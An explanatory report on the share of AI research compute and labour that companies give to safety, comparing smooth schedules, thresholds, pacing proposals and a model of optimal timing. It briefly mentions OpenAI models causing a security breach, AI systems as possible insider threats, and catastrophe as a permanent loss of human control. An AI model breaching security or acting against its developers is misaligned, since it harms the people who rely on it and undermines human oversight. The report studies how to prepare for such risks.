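# Smooth schedules and threshold triggers for the safety share of automated AI research

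## What the safety share is and why it might change

The safety share of an AI company is the fraction of its AI research labour or research compute that goes to safety research. Compute is the working time of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and testing. Capability research makes the systems more able, for example by training stronger models or finding better methods. Both use the same staff and chips and, increasingly, the same AI systems, so every company divides these resources between them, whether or not it publishes the split. It can fix the share once, revisit it whenever managers see fit, or follow a rule that adjusts the share in response to measured signs of danger.

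### AI systems as research labour

A few years ago the division depended mainly on hiring and chips. AI systems now also supply a good part of the labour. *When AI builds itself* gives internal figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The best Claude model averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

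Anthropic has since graded its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, and people were involved in every part that was measured. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR put recent progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the gain to AI.

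This labour is unusually easy to move between kinds of research. A person who has spent five years making training runs efficient cannot become a good interpretability researcher in a week, and recruiting one takes time too. A general-purpose model can already attempt both jobs, so the company only has to change its instructions and its allotment of chips. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration on a safety research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the fraction recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour.

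Companies can also move chips between uses quickly. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tested and hardened its research systems, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

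A company can reassign the execution of research in days, but the people who choose problems and judge results remain about as scarce as before. In the Claude demonstration, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude produced more code. Hardware is a smaller obstacle. In the filing that Gan quotes, the company warns that dedicated or leased infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change.

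### A share of what?

A safety share is hard to interpret without knowing the total it is measured against. For example, a hypothetical company has 100,000 chips and uses half for research and half to serve customers. Its safety research uses 4,000 chips, 150 of the company's 1,000 research staff, and 50,000 of the 200,000 hours its AI agents work each week.

| Base | Company total | Safety research | Safety share |
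|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 4% |
| Research compute | 50,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 8% |
| Research staff | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| AI-agent labour | 200,000 hours a week | 50,000 hours a week | 25% |

All four percentages describe the same work, and a spokesperson could honestly quote any of them. The spread in the example reflects a real difference in compute needs. Safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to Anthropic, as reported by IT之家, so counting chips tends to give a lower figure than counting people or agents.

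The base also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the company buys 40,000 more chips to serve its customers. Its safety share of all compute drops from 4 to just under 3 percent, although the safety teams have as many chips as before. Or suppose it halts a training run that occupied 20,000 research chips and leaves them idle. If the company counts only chips in use, the safety share of research compute rises from 8 to 13 percent, although the safety teams run no more experiments than before. A rule based only on the share would count that pause as a large increase in safety effort. Whether it should depends on the rule's purpose, because a pause delays more dangerous systems but doesn't add to knowledge of how to make them safe.

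Published models and proposals also use different bases for the share. Gan uses a reference company that spends 50 percent of all compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. Its safety share is 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish their allocation. In their example, which uses made-up but plausible numbers, 64 percent goes to capability research and development, 4 percent to other research and development, 19 percent to customers, and the rest to smaller uses and idle chips. The 4 percent is about 6 percent of research compute. The best-known targets differ as well. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, while Bengio and colleagues called for at least one third of research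 budgets.

The numerator also needs a careful definition. Dean and Larsen's example has a separate 4 percent for classifiers, programs that watch for misuse by customers. Running them protects people but produces little new knowledge, so it counts as safety spending but not safety research. Including it would double the company's apparent safety share of all compute. Research that helps both safety and capabilities is harder to classify. For example, a better method of finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather count some harmless work as capability work than let capability work be classified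 as something else. That is the prudent choice for a limit on capability research, but it also makes the measured safety share lower than it would be at a company that sorts projects by their stated purpose.

### The figures companies have published

Anthropic published what seems to be the only direct estimate from a leading company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

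Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Both are shares of research and development compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research and development took two thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, safety work would have used 4 percent of the total.

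The 6 percent figure classifies compute by purpose. The 12 percent figure classifies it by who drives the work, and doesn't by itself show how much of that work was for safety. An experiment that Claude designs and runs to test a safety method could count toward both figures, so they can't be added to get 18 percent, and they don't imply that AI systems did twice as much capability research as safety research. The 12 percent figure is also compatible with the finding that Claude led 26 percent of research work, because the 26 percent measures work rather than chip time and comes from a different month.

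One week is also a short window, so a large training run that starts or ends within it can shift the percentages a good deal, as the arithmetic of the invented company suggests. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on slowing frontier development. The 6 percent is best read as a rough starting level rather than a grade for effort.

Comparable figures from other companies are missing. The nearest from OpenAI, in Constantin's report, is the roughly 20 percent that a new monitoring system adds to the compute used by the work it covers. This isn't a safety share, because it applies only to the covered work. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the addition would equal 2 percent of the total, and all of it would go to monitoring current systems rather than to research on safer ones.

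Outsiders have instead estimated the safety share of the research that companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collects the titles of each company's publications, uses a language model to judge whether each is about safety, and estimates how the proportion changes over time. This method allows companies to be compared without access to their records. But it counts a short blog post as much as a year-long project and misses unpublished work, which probably includes much of each company's capability research. The comparison is also less reliable because, as the analysis notes, Google DeepMind's figure draws on an index of papers, while those of OpenAI and Anthropic draw on what the companies choose to feature on their websites.

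### Why one share may be wrong at every date

Gan points out that every chip assigned to safety research is unavailable for serving paying customers or developing stronger models. While AI systems are too weak to do great damage, a high safety share gives up useful products and scientific progress for modest protection. Gan assumes that danger rises with capability, because stronger models are more likely to act on unintended goals and harder to control. A share that looked generous for earlier systems may therefore be far too small for later ones. A company that picks one share for the whole period will probably choose something in between, which is too high at first and too low at the end.

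As a hypothetical example, suppose danger is low for 15 months and then high for 5, while the company's research compute stays constant. A fixed safety share of 15 percent would put only a quarter of the total safety compute into the dangerous months. A share of 5 percent for the first 15 months and 45 percent for the last 5 would use the same total but put three quarters of it into the dangerous months.

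Growth in compute weakens this argument, because a fixed share grows with the total. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent provides twice as much compute after half a year. At that rate, nearly half of the safety compute under a fixed share would be available in the last 5 of the 20 months. But capability research, which brings the danger, grows at the same pace.

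Timing is the more serious problem. Knowledge gained from early safety research helps protect every later month, while work begun when the danger is greatest may finish too late to help. Gan finds that, in the baseline case, safety compute taken from customers should be largest early on, relative to the compute customers use. Rising danger therefore shows that the right safety share depends on circumstances that change within months, but not that the share should rise in step with the danger. A company would need some luck to pick a single share that suits all those circumstances.

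A rule can respond to those changes by tying the safety share to a signal, a measured quantity such as the speedup. The speedup is the pace of AI progress as a multiple of its pace before AI contributed much to AI research. Under a smooth schedule, each small rise in the speedup brings a small rise in the safety share, so a company might go from 6 to 7 percent one month and to 9 percent the next. Under a step rule, the share stays the same until the speedup crosses a threshold, then jumps from, say, 6 to 30 percent. A staircase rule has several thresholds, with a smaller jump at each.

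The choice between a smooth schedule and a threshold matters because measurements are uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that METR's estimate of a doubled pace had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Under a step rule with its threshold at 2, a company could use that evidence to defend either the lower share or the much higher one. A smooth schedule would set a share between the two, and the exact estimate would matter less. But a threshold is a plain commitment that outsiders can understand, and a large jump in the share forces managers to reorganise, whereas a series of small increases might leave every important project unchanged.

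As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have adopted a smooth schedule or a threshold trigger for its safety share. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic, in its September analysis, discussed reserving compute for safety work as one example of what a company could do, but did not commit to an amount or a trigger. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed that governments encourage companies to move resources into safety work or wider use of existing AI once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold.

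In the companies' latest exchange, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits on capability, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting the company's own loss curve and listing the measure's drawbacks. A limit like Pachocki's might well push a company to do more safety research, since that would be the way past it, but the company would still choose its own safety share.

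OpenAI's pause in August is the closest thing to a trigger in practice. Constantin reports that it followed a security breach by OpenAI's own models and a test after which the company could not rule out that a new model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Compute use changed abruptly in response to a warning sign, but managers decided at the time how much to change it and for how long. No company yet runs a rule that sets the safety share in advance, so the case for a smooth schedule or a threshold trigger rests on mathematical models and the record of similar rules in other fields.

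## The shapes a rule can take, and the shapes now proposed

A rule for the safety share is a function that takes the latest value of a signal, x, and returns a safety share, s. The simplest rule returns the same s for every x, and the others differ in how s rises with x. In these formulas, a is the lowest safety share and b is the highest.

| Shape | Safety share at signal x |
|---|---|
| Constant floor | s ≥ a, whatever x is |
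| Step | s = a if x < T; s = b if x ≥ T |
| Staircase | s = a plus the jump hᵢ for every threshold Tᵢ that x has reached |
| Ramp | s = a if x ≤ L; s = a + (b − a)(x − L)/(U − L) if L < x < U; s = b if x ≥ U |
| S-curve | s = a + (b − a)/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))) |

T is the threshold of the step rule, and the ramp starts at signal value L and ends at U. On the S-curve, m is the signal value at which the share is halfway between a and b, and k sets the steepness. The curve approaches a and b but never reaches them. A floor is a minimum, so the company may go above it. The other formulas fix the share exactly, though a regulator could turn any of them into a minimum by replacing the equals sign with "at least".

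### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses the speedup as its signal and measures its safety share as a percentage of research compute. Under a step rule, the share is 6 percent when the speedup is below 2.0 and 30 percent when it is 2.0 or above. Under a ramp, the share rises steadily from 6 percent at a speedup of 1.2 to 30 percent at 2.8. That is 24 percentage points over 1.6 units of speedup, or 15 points per unit, so between the two ends the share in percent is s = 6 + 15(x − 1.2), where x is the speedup.

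| Speedup | Step rule | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6% | 7.5% |
| 1.9 | 6% | 16.5% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 18% |
| 2.1 | 30% | 19.5% |
| 3.0 | 30% | 30% |

The two rules give the same share at a speedup of 3.0 and nearly the same at 1.3. They differ most around 2.0, where the ramp's share is almost 12 percentage points higher than the step rule's just below the threshold and 12 points lower at the threshold. If the company has 50,000 research chips, a rise in the speedup from 1.9 to 2.0 moves 12,000 of them to safety research under the step rule and 750 under the ramp.

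Averaged evenly over speedups from 1.2 to 2.8, the ramp and the step both give a safety share of 18 percent. The average over time depends on how the speedup grows. If it grows by the same percentage every month, it spends more time at the lower values, and the ramp averages 16.3 percent against 15.5 for the step. Because the averages are close, the example mostly isolates the effect of the rule's shape from the effect of spending more on safety.

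Both formulas also lower the share when the speedup falls, so a step rule can flip back and forth near its threshold. A company can add hysteresis by switching the higher share on at 2.0 and off only below 1.7. Between those values the share stays where it was, so at 1.8 it is 6 percent on the way up and 30 percent on the way down. A company can also combine a slope with a jump, for example by following the ramp up to 2.0 and then going straight to 30 percent, which cuts the jump from 24 points to 12.

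### How steep, and where

The shapes in the table are not fully distinct, because changing the numbers in one formula can turn it into another. For example, an S-curve from 6 to 30 percent with its midpoint at 2.0 is steepest at that midpoint, where its slope is k(b − a)/4. With k = 2.5, the slope there is 15 points per unit, the same as the ramp's, and both rules give 16.5 percent at 1.9 and 19.5 percent at 2.1.

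With k = 50, the curve gives 6.2 percent at a speedup of 1.9 and 29.8 percent at 2.1, almost the same as the step rule. As k increases without limit, the exponential term grows without limit for any speedup below 2.0, which pushes the share down to a, and shrinks to zero for any speedup above 2.0, which pushes the share up to b. At exactly 2.0, the share is 18 percent for every k.

The steep curve is mathematically smooth, but in practice it works as a step because nearly all of its rise falls within the error in measuring the speedup. The share it sets doubles from about 12 to 24 percent as the speedup goes from 1.98 to 2.02, and the wide range around METR's estimate shows that nobody can measure the speedup that finely.

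Similarly, a staircase approaches a ramp as its jumps get smaller. Suppose a company divides the ramp's 24 points into n equal jumps, divides the ramp's range of speedups into n equal intervals, and puts a threshold in the middle of each interval. The staircase then never differs from the ramp by more than half a jump, or (b − a)/2n. The step rule has one jump and differs from the ramp by up to 12 points. Four jumps of 6 points, at speedups of 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, stay within 3 points of it. With 24 one-point jumps the gap is at most half a point, which is probably too small for anyone to check, given Dean and Larsen's argument that even robust auditing of compute would leave an error of about 6 percent.

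In practice, a ramp also changes the safety share in steps, because a company has to read the signal and reallocate chips on some schedule. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing compute allocations perhaps every two weeks. If the speedup rose by 0.1 between two readings, the ramp would raise the safety share by 1.5 points at once.

The company therefore has to choose how steeply the safety share should rise and at what speedups. Position matters as much as steepness. If the ramp starts at a speedup of 1.6 instead of 1.2 and keeps the same slope, the share at 2.0 drops from 18 to 12 percent. Moving the step's threshold from 2.0 to 2.2 changes the share only between those speedups, but at 2.1 it cuts the share from 30 to 6 percent.

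### What the current proposals would change

Much of the current debate about slowing AI uses the term "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as developing AI faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when they are not. That sounds like a smooth schedule, whereas a pause is an abrupt change. But Leicht also complains that no one knows how pacing would work in practice, and the concrete proposals take several different shapes.

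The main commitment in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, outlining legislation that would include speed limits on AI research in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists options for the US government and presents them as tentative. The same group published Dean and Larsen's compute proposal three months later. The Institute for Progress (IFP) adds a conditional rule, and the call by Bengio and colleagues to spend one third of research budgets on safety is still a common reference point.

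| Commitment or proposal | What it moves | What it responds to | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: at least one third of research budgets | Safety share | Nothing | Constant floor |
| Lifland and colleagues: at least 25% of compute for safety, 70% for customers | Safety share and capability share | Capability measurements, through later revisions | Floors that the government adjusts |
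| Dean and Larsen: at most 15% of compute for capability research | Capability share | A starting date | Constant ceiling |
| Anthropic: "dramatic acceleration" threshold | Safeguards and reporting | Pace of AI progress | Step |
| IFP: if-then reallocation | Capability share | A risk threshold | Step |
| Lifland and colleagues: nine-month lag | Speed | Age of each model | Step for each model |
| Amodei: 14-day wait, or 60 to 90 days | Speed | Age of each model | Step for each model |
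| Lifland and colleagues: at most 1% existential risk a month | Whatever the company chooses | Assessed risk | Continuous once it binds |

Only two of these proposals set a safety share directly, and neither includes a formula linking the share to a signal. The others affect safety research indirectly, by restricting capability research or requiring particular safeguards.

### Fixed shares

Under the one-third floor, a company must meet the same safety share at a speedup of 1 as at a speedup of 3. Nobody has to measure danger or argue about whether a threshold has been passed. The drawback is that a company starting near 6 percent would have to increase its share more than fivefold at once, and would then never have to raise it again, however dangerous its research became.

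OpenAI's 2023 pledge took another form. The company promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, which is a fixed amount rather than a fixed share. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, an amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to 5 percent after a year.

Lifland and colleagues' floors are much stricter. Together they take up 95 percent of all compute, leaving 5 percent for capability research and everything else. For work to qualify as safety compute under their plan, the company must publish nearly all the code and outputs, so that any capability advance made with that compute would also reach its competitors. The work doesn't have to pass a test of its purpose.

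They would also have the government measure what frontier models can do, for instance with an index that combines many benchmarks, and use the results to adjust the floors. The shape of the rule would then depend on how often officials changed the floors and by how much. Small monthly changes would come close to a ramp, and a large revision every year or two would be a staircase. Without a formula, companies could only guess at the next floor.

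As a stopgap, Lifland and colleagues also suggest a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for serving customers. Read literally, that requirement would also stop any safety research that needs compute.

Dean and Larsen instead propose capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027. They estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

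A ceiling frees compute but doesn't determine where it goes. In an illustration by Dean and Larsen with a slightly looser limit, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of all compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent, while research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent. As a share of research compute, that last category rises from 6 to 37 percent. Its absolute amount nearly triples, but a large part of the apparent gain comes from the fall in total research compute.

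### Thresholds that trigger duties

The doubling in the running example comes from Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development. The current version of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

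Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be twice what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. The last condition matters because AI could speed up research while other sources of progress decline. If the overall pace stayed flat as a result, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met.

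A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Because yearly gains multiply, a doubled year would have to bring roughly an 81-fold gain.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done, because progress depends on chips as well as labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that labour would have to increase tenfold. A company that set its threshold at a doubling of labour would therefore reach it long before one that set its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress.

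The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it either observes or expects, and in November the company judged the threshold met on the strength of future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Crossing it brings these duties:

- Fund and complete ambitious security projects against the best-equipped attackers.
- Log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems themselves.
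- Assess the models' alignment systematically, using interpretability and adversarial tests of the assessment methods.
- Get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- Publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

This is a step in safeguards. The work needs staff and chips, so the safety share might well rise, but Anthropic hasn't said by how much. Some of the work is also security rather than safety research, and Anthropic could meet the whole list by expanding, without cutting capability research.

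In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development, but only in situations that depend on competitors. One is when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. Another is when it has strong evidence that every rival that will soon have one can show it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to its managers.

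Anthropic used to have a sharper rule. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it had promised to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that promise in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors raced ahead. A large step puts whoever takes it first at a disadvantage, and the larger the step, the stronger the temptation to rewrite the rule as the threshold approaches.

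A staircase of several thresholds would soften this. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder versions of the same duties. The March 2025 version had a similar structure, with one level for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration.

IFP's rule would directly govern how a company allocates its resources. A company past the threshold could move its chips and talent to wider use of existing AI instead of safety work. IFP's definition of safety work includes strengthening society's defences as well as improving the models.

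The rule therefore lowers the capability share without necessarily increasing safety research. If Gan's reference company responded by moving 20 percent of its total compute from capability research to serving customers, safety's share of its research compute would rise from 9 to 14 percent with no additional safety research.

IFP makes a political argument for a threshold. People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how much automation can speed up research. Someone who expects little acceleration can agree to a demanding rule with a high threshold because they expect it never to apply. They would not have that reason to accept a ramp that began at today's speedup, since it would impose some burden from the first month.

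### Waiting periods

A waiting period controls speed by keeping new models out of the research that produces their successors. Lifland and colleagues' best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next ones, and may lengthen it over time. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

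For any single model, a fixed wait is a step, with no permitted use one day and full use the next. Across a series of models, it behaves more smoothly. If c(t) is the capability of the best finished model at time t, and d is the length of the wait, researchers can use capability c(t − d). The gap between c(t) and c(t − d) is roughly the pace of progress times d. At a speedup of 2, a 14-day wait withholds progress that would once have taken 28 days, and a nine-month lag withholds 18 months' worth. The wait therefore becomes more restrictive as research accelerates, without anyone having to measure the speedup.

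A short wait has a modest effect, however, because research continues on the previous AI system. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress with different waits. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how much better each new system is at research. Still, a delay of about four months is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said pacing might provide.

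A wait doesn't set a safety share, but it could change which models do the safety research. As The Straits Times reports it, Amodei's restriction covers work that makes future frontier models more capable. Anthropic could presumably use its newest model for safety research immediately and for capability research two weeks later. Lifland and colleagues' lag applies to AI research and development in general, so safety researchers would apparently have to wait too.

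Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will delay it further if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. That is an actual jump in the safety share of a company's labour, although no rule produced it. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it.

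Lifland thinks all this goes in the right direction but not far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, development would resume as slowly as the US could manage without losing to China. His proposal is thus a very large step followed by a slope.

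### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if governments could make it work. Independent assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance per month of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. If the risk stayed at that maximum for a year, the chance of catastrophe within the year would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent.

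The ceiling acts as a continuous rule once it binds, even though it looks like a threshold. A company that reaches it has to slow down just enough to stay under the limit, rather than make a fixed jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to use 50 percent of its compute for capability research, and that each percentage point adds q to its monthly hazard. While q is 0.01 percent, the hazard is 0.5 percent and the ceiling has no effect. The ceiling starts to bind when q reaches 0.02 percent, which brings the hazard to 1 percent. From there the largest permitted capability share, in points, is 1 percent divided by q: 40 points when q is 0.025 percent, 25 when it is 0.04 percent and 20 when it is 0.05 percent.

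It also gives the company a reason to do safety research without prescribing an amount. If better safety methods cut q from 0.04 to 0.03 percent, the permitted capability share rises from 25 to 33 points. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies would even have reason to agree on safer AI designs that were ten times less efficient than the alternatives. A fixed floor of 25 percent gives no such reason, because a company must devote the same share to safety whether its safety research succeeds or fails.

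The response stays gradual only if the risk estimates change gradually and the company can adjust its work in small steps. If an assessor doubled an estimate after an alarming incident, the permitted capability share would halve at once. A company also can't always trim a large training run by a few percent, so it might have to postpone the whole run.

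## How much a gradual schedule gains when the danger is known

Suppose a company knows how danger grows with capability and can measure capability exactly. Then the shape of its rule matters only because it determines when safety research happens. Gan calculates the gain from good timing by comparing a constant safety share with a single switch and with staircases of six and twelve levels, holding the cost to customers fixed. A single well-placed switch achieves most of the gain. This switch goes from a high safety share to a low one, whereas the step and the ramp in the running example go from low to high.

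### Gan's model, step by step

The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI systems can automate coding and ends when they outperform the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A companion paper by Gan, on risk ceilings and development deadlines, uses the same equations for research and danger. The signal here is capability itself, F, and x is a share of compute.

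| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| t | Months since the start | 0 to 18 at full speed |
| F | Capability | 0 at the start, 1 at the end |
| K | The company's total compute | 1 at the start, doubling every six months |
| x, s, i | Shares of all compute for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% |
| φ | How productive the current model makes capability research | Rises tenfold over the period |
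| S | Stock of safety knowledge | 0 at the start |
| σ | Knowledge added per month at a 5% safety share | 0.086 |
| h | Hazard from using a model of capability F | Rises with F |
| k | Hazard per unit of capability gained | Rises with F |
| λ | Hazard that remains after safety knowledge has reduced it | |
| H | λ added up over the whole period | 1.39 at full speed |
| P | Probability of catastrophe | 75% at full speed |

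The three shares add up to one, so x + s + i = 1. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

The square root gives diminishing returns, so a company that halves x keeps 71 percent of its pace. Because compute keeps growing, halving x for the whole period delays the end by only about four months.

Safety knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

Half of the learning at a 5 percent safety share needs no dedicated compute and might come from sources such as studying the models the company has already deployed. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up overall learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 percent speeds it up by half.

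Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives. Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard, which takes about eight months at a 5 percent safety share and a little over five at 20 percent. In the baseline this knowledge never wears out and works as well on strong models as on weak ones. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions, so h builds up with every month spent at a given capability. k represents the danger of training a stronger model, however long the training takes. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same factor, e^(−S). The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its probability over the period is P = 1 − e^(−H).

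Customers value both the amount of compute that serves them and the quality of the models. The value they receive at time t is

e^(−rt) × √(i × K × 10^F)

where r is a discount rate of 3 percent a year and 10^F is model quality, which rises tenfold. A regulator caps their total loss. In the main comparison the cap is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period at full speed, or about 2.1 months' worth of services. A constant customer share costs them the fraction 1 − √(i/0.45), so this budget allows i to fall from 45 to about 35 percent. The freed compute raises the safety share from 5 to 14.77 percent.

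### What a second level adds, and a twelfth

All the rules in this comparison keep capability research at 50 percent of compute and take the extra safety compute from customers, so capability follows its full-speed path. Every rule except full speed uses the 11.5 percent budget.

| Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.00% | |
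| 14.77% throughout | 57.68% | −17.32 points |
| 25.8%, then 5% | 52.14% | −5.54 points |
| Six levels | 51.14% | −1.00 point |
| Twelve levels | 51.01% | −0.13 points |

Most of the improvement comes from simply doing more safety research. Better timing lowers the probability by a further 6.67 percentage points, and a single switch achieves 83 percent of that further reduction.

A schedule with twelve levels closely approximates a smooth one. When Gan solved the twelve-level rules again with 16 and 24 levels, the probability changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. So if the company knows the danger, a smooth schedule improves the probability by about one percentage point over the best single step.

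A badly timed step loses more than that. The best time to switch is when F reaches 0.3. Gan also tested other milestones, with a rule that could cut capability research as well. Switching at 0.2 or 0.4 is less than a percentage point worse than switching at 0.3. Switching at 0.6 gives a probability of 54.53 percent, and switching at 0.9 gives 56.98 percent, hardly better than a constant share.

Because progress accelerates, the company reaches a capability of 0.3 only in month 12 of 18. Until then, safety gets 25.8 percent of all compute, or 34 percent of research compute. At full speed, only about 12 percent of the total hazard falls before that date. The company therefore does its extra safety research while the danger is small, and cuts safety's share to the 5 percent minimum before most of the danger arrives. The twelve-level rule follows the same pattern. It starts with more than a third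 of all compute in safety and reaches the minimum when F is 0.5, around month 15.

Gan doesn't report the opposite rule, in which the share starts low and jumps as danger grows, but the same equations give an estimate of its effect. A company that stayed at 5 percent until month 12 could then raise the share to about 21 percent at the same total cost to customers. In this model, its probability of catastrophe would be about 69 percent, compared with 58 percent for a constant share.

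### Why the safety share falls

The result depends on treating safety knowledge, S, as a stock. Let A be the hazard still ahead, which is λ summed from now until the end of the period. A small addition to S lowers every later hazard by the same proportion, so a unit of knowledge is worth A. This value is highest on the first day and falls to zero on the last.

At the best allocation, moving a little compute from customers to safety gains exactly as much as it costs. Otherwise the company could do better by moving more or less. Per unit of compute share, the gain and the cost are

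gain = A × σ / (4√(0.05s))

cost = ν × e^(−rt) × √(K × 10^F) / (2√i)

where ν is the price of lost customer services, measured in hazard. It stays the same throughout because the budget is a single total for the whole period. Setting gain equal to cost, and collecting the unchanging terms into one constant, gives

s/i = constant × (A × σ)² × e^(2rt) / (K × 10^F)

Over the period, A shrinks while K and 10^F grow, and all three changes lower the ratio of safety to customer compute. Customers get more from a given share of compute as the company adds chips and improves its models, but a given safety share produces knowledge at the same rate however many chips it represents. Only the discount rate raises the ratio, and its effect is small.

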